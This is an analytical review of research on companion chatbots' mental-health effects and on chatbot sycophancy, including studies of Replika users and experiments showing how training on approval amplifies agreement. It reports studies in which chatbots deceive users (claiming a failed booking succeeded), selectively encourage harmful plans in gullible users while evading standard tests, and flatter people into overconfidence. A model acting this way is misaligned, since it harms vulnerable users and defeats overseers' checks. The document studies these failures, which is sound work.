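*Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) provided the most striking evidence in favour of companion chatbots. It was published on 22 January 2024, about five weeks before Setzer's death. The researchers had surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika in late 2021. Thirty (3%) said that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. One wrote that it had "almost certainly" been "solely responsible" for this on at least one occasion.

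These students brought up suicide themselves when answering open questions about their lives and the app. The researchers did not lead them to say it, but other students with similar experiences may not have mentioned them. Of all the students in the study, 63% reported at least one benefit, such as comfort, something like therapy, or a positive change in how they lived. Among students who did not mention a prevented suicide attempt, 23% said Replika had encouraged their relationships with other people, and 8% said it had displaced those relationships. The other 69% reported neither.

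A conversation with a chatbot may well have helped some people through a terrible night. The survey cannot show how many would otherwise have attempted suicide, because it had no comparison group and relied on what people believed about their own past. It is also unclear what the 3% refers to. The paper's summary describes students whose "suicidal ideation" Replika halted, while the results describe attempts it prevented, and many people who think about suicide never attempt it.

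The choice of participants also favoured Replika, because everyone had to have used it for more than a month. This excluded people who had tried it, disliked it and left. A survey of current users also leaves out anyone who died, even though it can include people who credit the app with saving their lives. Maples and colleagues found no clear pattern of harm, though one student reported feeling dependent on Replika for their mental health. They acknowledged the selection bias and called for more research before anyone drew conclusions. They later published a correction stating that a Stanford University institute had funded the work.

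Clinical psychologists from the University of California, Berkeley, had also written scripts for common therapeutic conversations in Replika, which later grew into a library of 10,000 phrases. If a user typed words that suggested depression, abuse or suicidal thoughts, the app referred them to a crisis line. These safeguards may account for some of the benefit. If so, the results are weak evidence about companions without them. The Reddit posts are some evidence against that explanation, since few people there credited the mental health tools and most said the companionship had helped.

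The favourable findings and the alarming ones came from the same product, Replika, in overlapping years. Both are plausible, since people often came to Replika because they were already struggling, and a chatbot that attracts such people has more chances both to help and to do harm. In *Assessing the Topics and Motivating Factors Behind Human-Social Chatbot Interactions* (2022), 14 of 59 users said they had first tried it because of loneliness, and 5 because of problems such as anxiety or depression. *Replika in the Metaverse* (2022) describes a radio interview in which Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, emphasised the help it could offer, defending relationships with the app as important to people with disabilities who need a connection.

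### What chatbots said to people in danger

Other researchers studied how conversational programs answered people who needed help, rather than the relationships people formed with them. In a 2016 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Adam Miner and colleagues tested four phone assistants (Siri, Google Now, S Voice and Cortana) with nine statements about mental health, violence and physical health. Only Siri and Google Now responded to "I want to commit suicide" with a suicide helpline, and none of the four offered a helpline in response to "I am depressed".

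In 2018, Bickmore and colleagues gave 54 people medical problems to solve with Siri, Alexa or Google Assistant, then asked what they would do based on the answers. People completed only 43% of the tasks. In 29% of the completed tasks, they chose an action that could have caused harm, and in 16% the action could have killed someone. The paper by Maples and colleagues seems to reuse the 43% and 16% as error rates for chatbots based on language models, which these assistants were not.

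For a BBC investigation in the same year, Geoff White sent two mental health chatbots, Wysa and Woebot, messages that a child might write. Neither told an apparent victim of sexual abuse to seek emergency help, and the Children's Commissioner for England said the apps were not fit for young people to use.

None of these programs was a companion, and all of them differed technically from Character.AI's and OpenAI's models. The tests are useful mainly as a method. Before launch, a developer could have typed the same statements into a new chatbot and read the answers in an afternoon, without answering any theoretical questions about attachment.

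In an August 2023 editorial for *Schizophrenia Bulletin*, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots might also feed delusions in people prone to psychosis. Talking to a chatbot feels like talking to a person, even though the user knows it isn't one, and Østergaard thought this contradiction could encourage delusional explanations. He had no actual cases and gave invented examples, such as a patient who believes that a foreign intelligence agency controls the chatbot. His warning came almost two years before most of the reports of psychosis among ChatGPT users, but he based it on how realistic and mysterious chatbots seem, so readers would not have learned from it to test for flattery.

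### Italy and Belgium, 2023

In early February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing the data of Replika's Italian users because it was concerned about children and emotionally fragile people. Replika asked new users for a name, an email address and a gender, but it did not check their age or block people who said they were under age. The authority also objected that some of the chatbot's replies were unsuitable for minors. This legal decision about data and contracts added no new evidence about psychological effects, but after it, companies with similar products could not easily claim that nobody had thought of the risk to children.

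The following month, the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a man in his thirties had died by suicide after talking for six weeks to a chatbot on the app Chai. He had become desperate about climate change. The chatbot was called Eliza but was unrelated to Weizenbaum's program. His widow told the newspaper that he would still be alive without those conversations. Her account is serious evidence, but it cannot establish the cause because he was already in distress when the conversations began. Maples and colleagues cite the case as a sign that chatbots might sometimes contribute to suicidal thoughts.

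### Would any of this have justified an age limit?

The evidence on adults was mixed. In most of the studies, more people described benefits than harm, and nobody knew how many users became dependent. Randomised trials with modern chatbots did not appear until 2025. But a careful reader could have made predictions specific enough for a company to act on: some users would become strongly attached, some would disclose suicidal thoughts, the chatbot would respond badly to a few of those disclosures, and sudden changes to the product would upset people who depended on it.

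Researchers knew almost nothing about children's emotional attachment to chatbots. Torres interviewed only users over 18, and the other researchers who recruited Replika users also studied adults.

| Research | People studied | Ages |
|---|---|---|
| Skjuve and colleagues | 18 interviewed | Average 36 |
| Xie and Pentina | 14 interviewed | 18 to 60, one unknown |
| Laestadius and colleagues | 500 Reddit usernames | Unknown |
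| Maples and colleagues | 1,006 surveyed | 18 and over |
| Torres | 20 interviewed | Over 18 |

Some of the anonymous Reddit users may have been minors, but nobody can tell which. A later survey of 29 people in romantic relationships with Replika included users as young as 16, according to the blog Sex and Psychology, but that sample is too small to show much about teenagers. Laestadius and colleagues also cite a 2019 paper on young people's views on the ethics of mental health chatbots, not on how the chatbots affect them.

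It is odd that so few researchers studied teenagers and young adults, since Xie and Pentina believed that they made up most of Replika's users and recommended that future research focus on them. Ethics committees usually require parental consent for research on minors, which may have deterred researchers, especially from studying an app that some people used for sexual conversations.

A judgement about what Character.AI should have done at launch has to rest on the evidence available in September 2022, when the service opened to the public. By then a developer could have read the tests of voice assistants, Skjuve's interviews, and Xie and Pentina's warning about teenagers. The paper by Laestadius and colleagues appeared that December, and the Italian order, the Belgian death and Østergaard's editorial all followed in 2023.

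Even before the Italian order, the evidence was on balance enough to justify keeping minors off companion chatbots, as a precaution, until someone had tested the chatbots with them. The evidence from adults identified plausible dangers, and the researchers closest to the subject had singled out teenagers as a particular concern. The case was considerably stronger after the order. There was still no proof of harm to teenagers in early 2024, but nobody had shown that the chatbots were safe for them either, and proof of harm is a strange standard to require for a product designed to form emotional bonds.

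The main drawback of a limit would have been excluding teenagers whom a companion might have helped. The students who credited Replika with preventing a suicide attempt tended to be younger than the others, so a companion may have helped some teenagers too, but all the students were adults. Delaying a limit also had a drawback. If losing a companion is as painful as the Reddit posts suggest, keeping teenagers out at launch is kinder than removing them after they have become attached.

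An age limit in the terms of service would have achieved little by itself. The Italian authority complained that Replika had no working age check, so a company that took the warning seriously would have needed to build one and accept losing some users.

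## Did AI safety researchers foresee sycophancy without psychology?

AI safety researchers had foreseen most of the sycophancy problem by late 2024. In September 2021 one predicted that training on human approval could produce "sycophant" models. In 2022 a team at Anthropic measured how often chatbots echoed their users' opinions, and in November 2024, five months before the April update, another group trained a chatbot that exploited gullible users in a simulation. None of these researchers drew much on studies of ingratiation or attachment. They started from the idea that optimising a system for approval teaches it whatever wins approval, including things that people approve of by mistake.

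### How training on approval produces agreement

A reward model gives each answer a score, r. Developers commonly fit these scores with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. It gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that raters prefer either one is 50%. When the scores differ by 0.5, the predicted chance that they prefer the higher-scored answer is 62%. So if raters prefer an agreeable answer to a correct but unwelcome one 62% of the time, the reward model learns to score the agreeable answer 0.5 higher.

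The developer then trains the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the way it answered before. A number called beta (β) sets the size of the penalty. Suppose that there are only two possible answers, that the chatbot first gives the agreeable one with probability q, and that the reward difference is d. Training then looks for the new probability p that maximises

p × d − β × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

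The first term is the extra reward from agreeing, and the bracket measures the drift. Setting the derivative to zero gives

p/(1 − p) = q/(1 − q) × exp(d/β)

Training multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by exp(reward difference / beta). With more than two possible answers, the same rule holds for any pair.

If a chatbot gives the agreeable answer 30% of the time before training, its odds of agreeing are 0.43. With a reward difference of 0.5 and a beta of 0.25, training multiplies those odds by exp(2), or about 7.4. The new odds are 3.2, so the chatbot agrees about 76% of the time, more often than the raters preferred the agreeable answer.

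The table repeats the calculation for other raters and for a stronger penalty, always starting from 30%.

| How often raters prefer the agreeable answer | Reward difference | Final rate, beta 0.25 | Final rate, beta 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | −0.20 | 16% | 22% |
| 50% | 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 56% | 0.24 | 53% | 41% |
| 62% | 0.50 | 76% | 54% |

If raters lean slightly towards agreement, training can make agreement a strong habit, and if they lean slightly the other way, it makes the chatbot less agreeable than it was. Real training is messier, because it rarely reaches this optimum and answers differ in many ways besides agreeableness. The direction in which raters lean matters a great deal here, but it is a fact about people that the formula leaves open. Before anyone had examined the ratings, the research on ingratiation was probably the best evidence of which way raters leaned.

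The calculation does not require the chatbot to want anything. In *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, Germani and Spitale (2026) argue that "sycophancy" is the wrong word because a sycophant flatters people to gain an advantage, whereas a language model has no interests. They add that the word may draw attention away from the developers who chose the rewards, and they prefer to call the models "complacent". The objection is fair, but it does not change the predictions.

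### The 2021 prediction

Ajeya Cotra, in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, compared an AI developer to an eight-year-old who inherits a company worth $1 trillion and has to hire an adult to run it. The child can judge applicants only by interviews and work trials. "Saints" want to help, "Sycophants" do whatever makes the child happy in the short term, and "Schemers" behave well until they have the job. All three can pass the child's tests. Cotra argued that human evaluators will likewise sometimes approve of bad behaviour because it looks good, and that training will then reinforce it.

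Cotra's examples were a financial-advice model that puts customers into Ponzi schemes, a biotechnology model that secretly releases germs it already knows how to treat, and a journalism model that invents stories to attract readers. None of them involves flattery or attachment to a chatbot. She called the odd behaviour of models at the time "innocuous" and worried about far more powerful ones.

Still, hindsight could not have influenced her essay, which she published more than three years before the April update. She identified the cause correctly, using only the premise that people make mistakes when they judge. She did not say which mistakes. A product manager who read the essay in 2021 would have learned to distrust approval as a measure of quality, but not to check whether the chatbot was telling users that their ideas were brilliant.

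Cotra also doubted that developers could stop bad behaviour by punishing it when they noticed it, because a model might learn to hide it better. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, made the same point about flattery in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025). He said a company that trains a model against sycophancy might instead teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious".

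### Measuring it

Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic carried out the first broad evaluation of sycophancy in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). An invented user introduced themselves, for instance as a 38-year-old PhD candidate in computer science at MIT, and then asked a multiple-choice question about politics, philosophy or research on language technology. The researchers counted how often the model picked the answer such a user would favour. The models tended to repeat users' views back, and larger models did so more.

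The test required few resources, and any developer could have run it from the end of 2022. It was also artificial, since few people start a conversation by briefly describing themselves and then asking a multiple-choice question.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for the behaviour in more ordinary conversations with five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more when the user said they had written it or liked it. When a user answered a correct reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. The assistants also went along with users who credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, even though they could name the right one when asked.

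Sharma and colleagues then examined the ratings themselves. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers, from data Anthropic had collected to train its models, on 23 features such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They then predicted which answer the rater had preferred from these features, using a formula of the same form as Bradley and Terry's. Their predictions were right for 71.3% of new pairs, about as accurate as those of a large reward model trained on the same data.

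Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted a rater's preference, and raters also tended to prefer truthful responses. No single feature changed the probability that a rater would prefer a response by more than about six percentage points, which corresponds to the 56% row of the table. That preference is much weaker than the one in the worked example, but on the same assumptions it would still take a chatbot from 30% to 53%.

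In a further experiment on 266 common misconceptions, the reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that confirmed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained why the user was wrong above the persuasive answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the persuasive answer scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also tended to choose the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. A developer could have acted on this by training a chatbot to give reasons when it disagrees.

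Training had mixed effects on sycophancy. Two kinds fell when Sharma and colleagues used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, but flattering feedback and the repetition of users' mistakes increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so they concluded only that human preferences were part of the cause.

### Learning from the users themselves

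Paid raters mostly judge conversations that aren't very personal. A chatbot's users can also rate its answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, at no cost to the company. OpenAI used such ratings in the April 2025 update. Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already simulated optimizing a model for user feedback in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024).

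They started with a small model from Meta that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers, and the researchers retrained it on the ratings over several rounds. There were four settings:

- In therapy-style conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- In the booking setting, the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through.
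- Some users were undecided about a harmful step, such as trying smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- On political questions, the chatbot learned to agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view.

These habits appeared within a few rounds. The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only some users rewarded encouragement, while the rest rewarded sound advice. They gave the first group backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

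Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not detect this. With 2% of users susceptible, the model scored no differently than before training. One attempted remedy, making safety data as much as 75% of the training material, improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful behaviour. Another had a result close to what Cotra had feared. A second model removed harmful conversations from the training data, which stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot began to talk users out of booking at all, for example by mentioning bad weather in New York.

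Williams and colleagues wrote the simulated users to reward bad answers, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people do. Two per cent is also more than ten times the share of users in whom OpenAI later saw signs of heightened emotional attachment, although being easy to exploit is different from being attached. Each conversation lasted only one or two exchanges, and training became unstable when the researchers tried longer ones, so the results are weak evidence about bonds that grow over months.

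Even so, no other work in AI safety had come closer to anticipating the cases that later reached the courts, in which a chatbot that seemed normal to most people allegedly harmed a few. The simulation did so by adding an assumption any clinician would have made, that some people are much more vulnerable than others.

### What research in 2025 and 2026 added

Companies replaced the assistants of 2023 long ago, and the simple explanation that human raters teach models to flatter has become harder to defend.

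Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of training. A model first learns to continue large amounts of text, then learns from example answers, and then learns from preferences between answers. On three tests, the models' sycophancy scores just before preference training were at least 92% of their scores just after it. Preference training raised the scores in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. One model's biggest jump on Perez's questions, 11.7 points, came from later training on problems whose answers can be checked.

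In the formula's terms, most of the agreeableness in these models was in the starting rate, q, and preference training multiplied it only slightly. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that many of the example answers came from larger models that had themselves learned from preferences, so human ratings may have shaped the small models indirectly. The findings may also not extend to larger models. They concern how models usually become agreeable, and don't explain why a chatbot already in use suddenly becomes more flattering after an update.

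In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) re-examined the ratings. They noted that agreeing with someone who is right is not sycophancy, so they judged whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, with ties in the rest. This preference for agreement was slightly weaker in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and almost absent in a third dataset designed to capture diverse values. It was often strongest where the user's claim deserved agreement.

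Bhattacharjee and colleagues regard this as weak support for blaming the raters, which seems right for these three datasets overall. But they did not train a model on the data, and even a slight preference for agreeable answers can have a strong effect if the penalty for drift is small. The averages also hide one worrying result. When a user made an invalid claim about morality or a personal conflict, the Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, compared with 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in the third dataset.

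A chatbot can also become more agreeable when another AI model grades its answers instead of a human, which is now a common practice among developers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to favour agreement, such as supportiveness and empathy, and had a model write grading instructions for each. The instructions for supportiveness told the grader to reward answers that "validate their views", although nobody had asked for flattery. A small model trained on such instructions agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite values. The effect is modest, and the researchers had chosen the values to produce it.

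They found a larger effect without any training. Placing a paragraph describing the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models they tested. The increases averaged 7 points and ranged from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Chatbots that remember their users may often have such a description available.

Other work suggests that sycophancy is several behaviours. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compared two of them, false agreement and praise. If a user claims that 18 − 12 = 5, for example, a model can agree, call the user brilliant, or do both. The researchers found different patterns in the model's internal activity for false agreement, justified agreement and praise. By strengthening or weakening one pattern, they could change that behaviour while the other two stayed almost the same.

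A model trained to stop agreeing with false claims may therefore still flatter people. Perez's questions measured only agreement, so a model could do well on them and still flatter its users. Psychologists studying ingratiation had long listed flattery and opinion conformity as separate tactics, and anyone who used their list would have tested for both from the start.

### What the tests left out

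Almost all of this work measured models' outputs. In their review of the field, *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found five ways of measuring sycophancy, none of which examined how people perceive it. The tests could show that a model had agreed with a false claim, but not whether the user then believed the claim more firmly or came back the next day. Later experiments on users took up those questions.

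Some harms are hard to detect from a chatbot's answers alone. In *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT*, Noshin and Sultana (2026) analysed 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. One person had described a conflict with a colleague, and ChatGPT confirmed every suspicion. The person later realised that they had read too much into it. A test could have caught this only if the tester had known what happened at the office. By a rough keyword count, about 2.6% of the discussion concerned delusions and 1.4% addiction. Noshin and Sultana had searched for terms related to sycophancy, so these figures don't measure how common the problems are among users.

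Psychology might also have improved the experiments that safety researchers ran. In the test with 266 misconceptions, the human raters judged answers to somebody else's mistake. Sharma and colleagues chose this design to find out whether independent people could tell good arguments from bad. But research on ingratiation had found that people spot flattery of others more easily than flattery of themselves, so the test probably understated how much a flattered user would like the flattering answer. Voters in Chatbot Arena, who judge answers to their own questions, leaned further towards agreement on invalid moral claims than Anthropic's paid raters did, but the datasets differ in other ways too, so this is only weak evidence.

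In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, safety researchers then at OpenAI, argued that training AI on human judgements would work only if researchers understood how people judge. They wrote that human reasoning is limited, biased and affected by emotion, and that experiments were needed to measure the size of these problems. Because machine learning researchers had little training in running experiments on people, Irving and Askell recommended that they work with social scientists who did.

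Irving and Askell's main example was debate, a proposed method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. The language models of 2019 could not argue well enough to test this, so they suggested having people play the debaters to learn whether judges reach the truth and which judges do it best.

This would have brought psychologists into AI safety six years before the April update, but to study when human judgement could be trusted as a training signal. Irving and Askell did not ask what the machine might do to people. Their programme could easily have tested whether judges favour a debater who flatters them, which would have measured the quantity that the formula does not specify, but it would have been much less likely to study lonely teenagers.

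The appeal had some influence, or at least some continuity with later work. Askell later moved to Anthropic and co-wrote the 2023 study with Sharma and colleagues. They ended by calling for methods, including debate, that go beyond the unaided ratings of non-experts.

### What safety funders paid for

Funders of AI safety supported research on sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder, for paying for computing power, and MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, for funding part of Tong's work. Williams ran the simulation of user feedback while at MATS.

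There is much less evidence on whether the same funders supported studies of users' wellbeing. None of the safety papers discussed here measured it, and the main studies of Replika users came from researchers in HCI, psychology, marketing and public health. This suggests that funders may have neglected the subject, but acknowledgements cover only projects that received funding. They can't show whether funders turned down proposals on wellbeing or never received any, and the claim of neglect depends heavily on which of these happened.

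The funders' general reasons are clearer. Open Philanthropy has said that it chooses causes by importance, neglectedness and the chance of making progress, and it supported AI safety mainly to prevent global catastrophes. Cotra worked there and, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, had studied how it might divide its budget between different views of what matters most. Her essay is not a statement of funding policy, but it shows how someone in her position could see sycophancy as an early and mostly harmless form of a problem that could one day leave important decisions to machines that did not share human values.

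On those criteria, passing over companion chatbots in 2021 was defensible. The possible harm was far smaller than a global catastrophe, and university researchers were already studying Replika. But the topic was more neglected than it looked, since hardly anyone was studying teenage users.

A better objection is that the two subjects overlap. Flattery seems to have made the chief executives Park and colleagues studied worse judges. If it does this to people generally, it also corrupts the ratings used in training. Even a funder who cared only about catastrophe would therefore have had a reason to study how weeks of flattery affect a person's judgement. Such a study could probably have been small, since the trial with Laura, the animated exercise adviser, needed about a hundred people and a month.

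## Do the older findings hold for models trained on human approval?

Someone could accept all the older findings and still doubt that they applied to ChatGPT, because its flattery was unscripted and continued beyond one short session.

*Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compares flattery by people with flattery by AI. A human flatterer wants something, usually from someone more powerful, and the target may guess this. A language model has no motive and is agreeable as a by-product of its training. People often flatter each other in front of others, who may ridicule it, but a chatbot's user is usually alone. People also flatter each other back, which users rarely do with a chatbot. A skilled human flatterer steers the conversation towards topics that invite praise, while a chatbot mostly agrees, in writing, with views the user has already stated.

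Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, add that older programs agreed with everyone in the same way. A language model adapts to each user's opinions, builds on what the user has said, and may sacrifice accuracy to do so. Researchers at Penn State found that models mirrored users' political views more when the models could accurately infer those views from the conversation.

On this view, the older experiments studied a different behaviour that goes by the same name. Ingratiation research dealt with flatterers who had a motive, and the reciprocity experiment dealt with an exchange of favours. Neither could show what happens when a machine with nothing to gain agrees with one person in private for six months.

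But these differences could make a chatbot's flattery either more or less effective than a colleague's. People have less reason to be suspicious of it, because there is no visible motive or audience, so it could affect them more. The lack of smiles and tone of voice could make it weaker. These are good reasons to doubt that the effect is the same size as in the older studies, but weaker reasons to expect no effect. Du and colleagues themselves expect people to respond to flattery from AI much as they do to flattery from people, because both appeal to the wish to think well of oneself.

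### A classic result that disappeared

A failed replication is better evidence for the sceptic. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the politeness experiment that Nass described on the radio. ("CASA" stands for "computers are social actors".) Participants read 20 facts about American culture on a desktop computer and took a 12-question test. The computer then told everyone they had answered eight correctly, and praised its own performance as a tutor. Finally, participants rated the session on adjectives such as "friendly" and "competent", either on the same computer or on an identical one in the next room.

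In the original 1994 study, which had about ten people in each group, people who rated a computer on that same computer gave it an average of 5.6, while those who rated it on a different computer gave it 4.5. The published statistics imply that this difference was about 1.6 standard deviations. Heyselaar tested 132 people and got an average of 5.7 in both groups. That sample was large enough to make a true difference of more than about 0.3 standard deviations unlikely.

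Her suggested explanation is that people treat machines as social actors only while the technology is new. In the early 1990s, even daily users mostly wrote emails and documents, and had never used a computer that behaved socially. She suggests that chatbots will lose this effect too. She cautions that participants today may assume that all computers share data over the internet, in which case they might have been equally polite to both. She also notes that she tested only politeness, one of the social responses that Nass and his colleagues reported.

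A follow-up preprint, *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, reports that adults under 30 no longer show the effect but that people aged 43 to 51 still do. It attributes this to familiarity with computers. Familiarity is only part of the explanation, since people in their forties have also used computers for decades. Perhaps their age when computers became common also matters. If so, teenagers who grow up with chatbots might eventually become less susceptible to them than their parents, though this is speculation.

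Other attempts to apply older findings to newer machines have had mixed results. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* repeated a 2019 experiment on chatbots with a conversational, human tone. The tone still made people feel more as if they were dealing with someone, but the effects were generally smaller than in the original. In *One size fits all?*, people treated robots less considerately than they treat other people.

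This evidence undermines the claim by Reeves and Nass that everyone responds to computers socially and automatically, whatever their experience. It is less relevant to ChatGPT, because Heyselaar's computer, like the original, called itself "this computer", never said "I", and expressed no emotion. A chatbot that says it understands how hard your week has been gives far stronger social cues. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* makes much the same point, and adds that chatbots are still new enough for the effect to apply even if Heyselaar is right.

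### Flattery in a single conversation

Experiments with language models can test the older predictions directly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough ones in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions or self-image rather than a factual claim. A model that answers "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you" flatters the user while contradicting them.

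They first counted how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, and compared this with human advice.

- On 3,027 general requests for advice, humans endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The models' average was 48 points higher.
- The second set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, all of them cases in which the community had decided that they had. The models took the user's side in 51%.
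- On 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time.

The human rate on the Reddit posts was zero only because Cheng and colleagues picked posts where the human verdict went against the poster. The other two rates leave out every answer that took no explicit side. For the typical model, only 885 of 3,027 answers to the general requests counted. These models nearly always took the user's side when they took one, but most of their answers took no side. Companies have since replaced most of these models, and the rates may have changed.

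The effects on people are less likely to become outdated. Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum. As before, the community had blamed the person asking in each dispute. Participants read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done, wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, and rated how right they felt and how willing they were to make amends.

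In the third experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. Researchers had instructed the chatbot either to take the user's side or to challenge them. The version that took the user's side endorsed users about as often as commercial models did. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the paper that they asked for ambiguous and fairly minor conflicts, partly to avoid distressing people.

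| Effect of the flattering replies, compared with the critical ones | Imagined disputes | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 43% to 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 21% to 28% lower | 10% lower |

The live conversation is closer to real use, and its effects were less than half the size of the largest ones in the imagined disputes. On the seven-point scale, people who talked to the flattering chatbot felt about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to make amends. Half of them apologised or admitted fault in their messages to the other person, compared with three quarters of the others.

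Participants also preferred the flattering replies, rating them 9% to 15% higher in quality. They trusted the flattering model's competence 6% to 8% more and its integrity 6% to 9% more, and they were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. Some called it "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their own view.

The second experiment came closest to a modern test of the 1997 hypothesis. All participants read replies written by AI, but Cheng and colleagues told some of them that a person had written the reply. Participants rated the supposed human as more trustworthy and were more willing to return to them. Yet flattery changed participants' judgement of the dispute by a similar amount whoever they thought had written it. The published margins of error suggest that the experiment could have missed a difference of up to about half a point. Still, knowing that a machine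 had written the reply did not visibly protect people from its influence, which is what the mindlessness account would predict.

The main weakness is that Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement only with criticism. They had no neutral condition because people tended to take neutral replies as approval. Some of the measured effect may therefore come from criticism making people humbler rather than from flattery making them more confident. The researchers also measured intentions straight after one session and didn't check whether participants later apologised or went back to the chatbot.

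### Political opinions and self-regard

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) used a better comparison in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) explains in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* that one group in their first experiment talked to GPT-4o about dogs and cats. The others discussed gun control with an agreeable version of GPT-4o, a version that questioned their views, or the model without special instructions. Two further experiments added other political topics and used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. The experiments had 3,285 participants in all, and the work was still an unreviewed preprint in January 2026.

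Brief conversations with the agreeable chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while the disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. People who talked to agreeable chatbots also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. These results are experimental support for the claim that flattery makes people overconfident, which Park and colleagues could only infer from correlations among chief executives.

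In the third experiment, some versions of the chatbot gave facts that supported the user's side, and others only validated the user. The one-sided facts accounted for most of the change in opinions, while the validation accounted for people's enjoyment. Balanced facts may therefore be a better remedy with chatbots than the study of executives suggested, at least for political opinions.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Participants tried to work out a hidden rule about numbers, which was that they were even. People who saw random even numbers found the rule 29.5% of the time, nearly five times as often as people who worked with an ordinary GPT chatbot. The chatbot had not been told to please anyone, but people did no better with it than with a version told to provide examples that confirmed their guesses. The ordinary chatbot could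 mislead people without saying anything false or complimenting them.

### A friendly manner can backfire

Friendliness and agreement seem to have different effects, though a chatbot like ChatGPT usually combines them. Sun and Wang had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with one of four versions of GPT-4o. Two versions moved towards the user's opinion during the conversation, and two stayed balanced. One version in each pair was warm and the other was neutral.

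Agreement made the neutral chatbot seem more genuine, which raised people's trust in it, but agreement from the warm chatbot seemed less authentic and lowered trust. Cheng and colleagues found a weaker version of this pattern, in which a warm, humanlike style reduced the extra trust in a flattering model's integrity, but the effect was barely statistically significant. Sun and Wang's groups had fewer than 60 people each and discussed a single topic for a few minutes, so their result alone would be weak evidence.

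Mishra found that people drop their usual suspicion of praise when a computer gives it. If people become suspicious again when a machine behaves like a person, gushing praise from a chatbot may be less effective than calm agreement, which is also harder for users to notice.

People do not necessarily follow advice from a chatbot they like. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) describes four experiments by the psychologist Sidney Scott-Sharoni. In a trivia quiz, people who rated the AI agent as more humanlike were less likely to change their answers to match it. When participants made moral decisions, such as what to do about an undercharged restaurant bill, they liked the humanlike voice more but listened to the robotic one more. In a trust game, they cooperated less and less with the humanlike agent over time. In a driving simulation, they did not consistently obey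 either kind.

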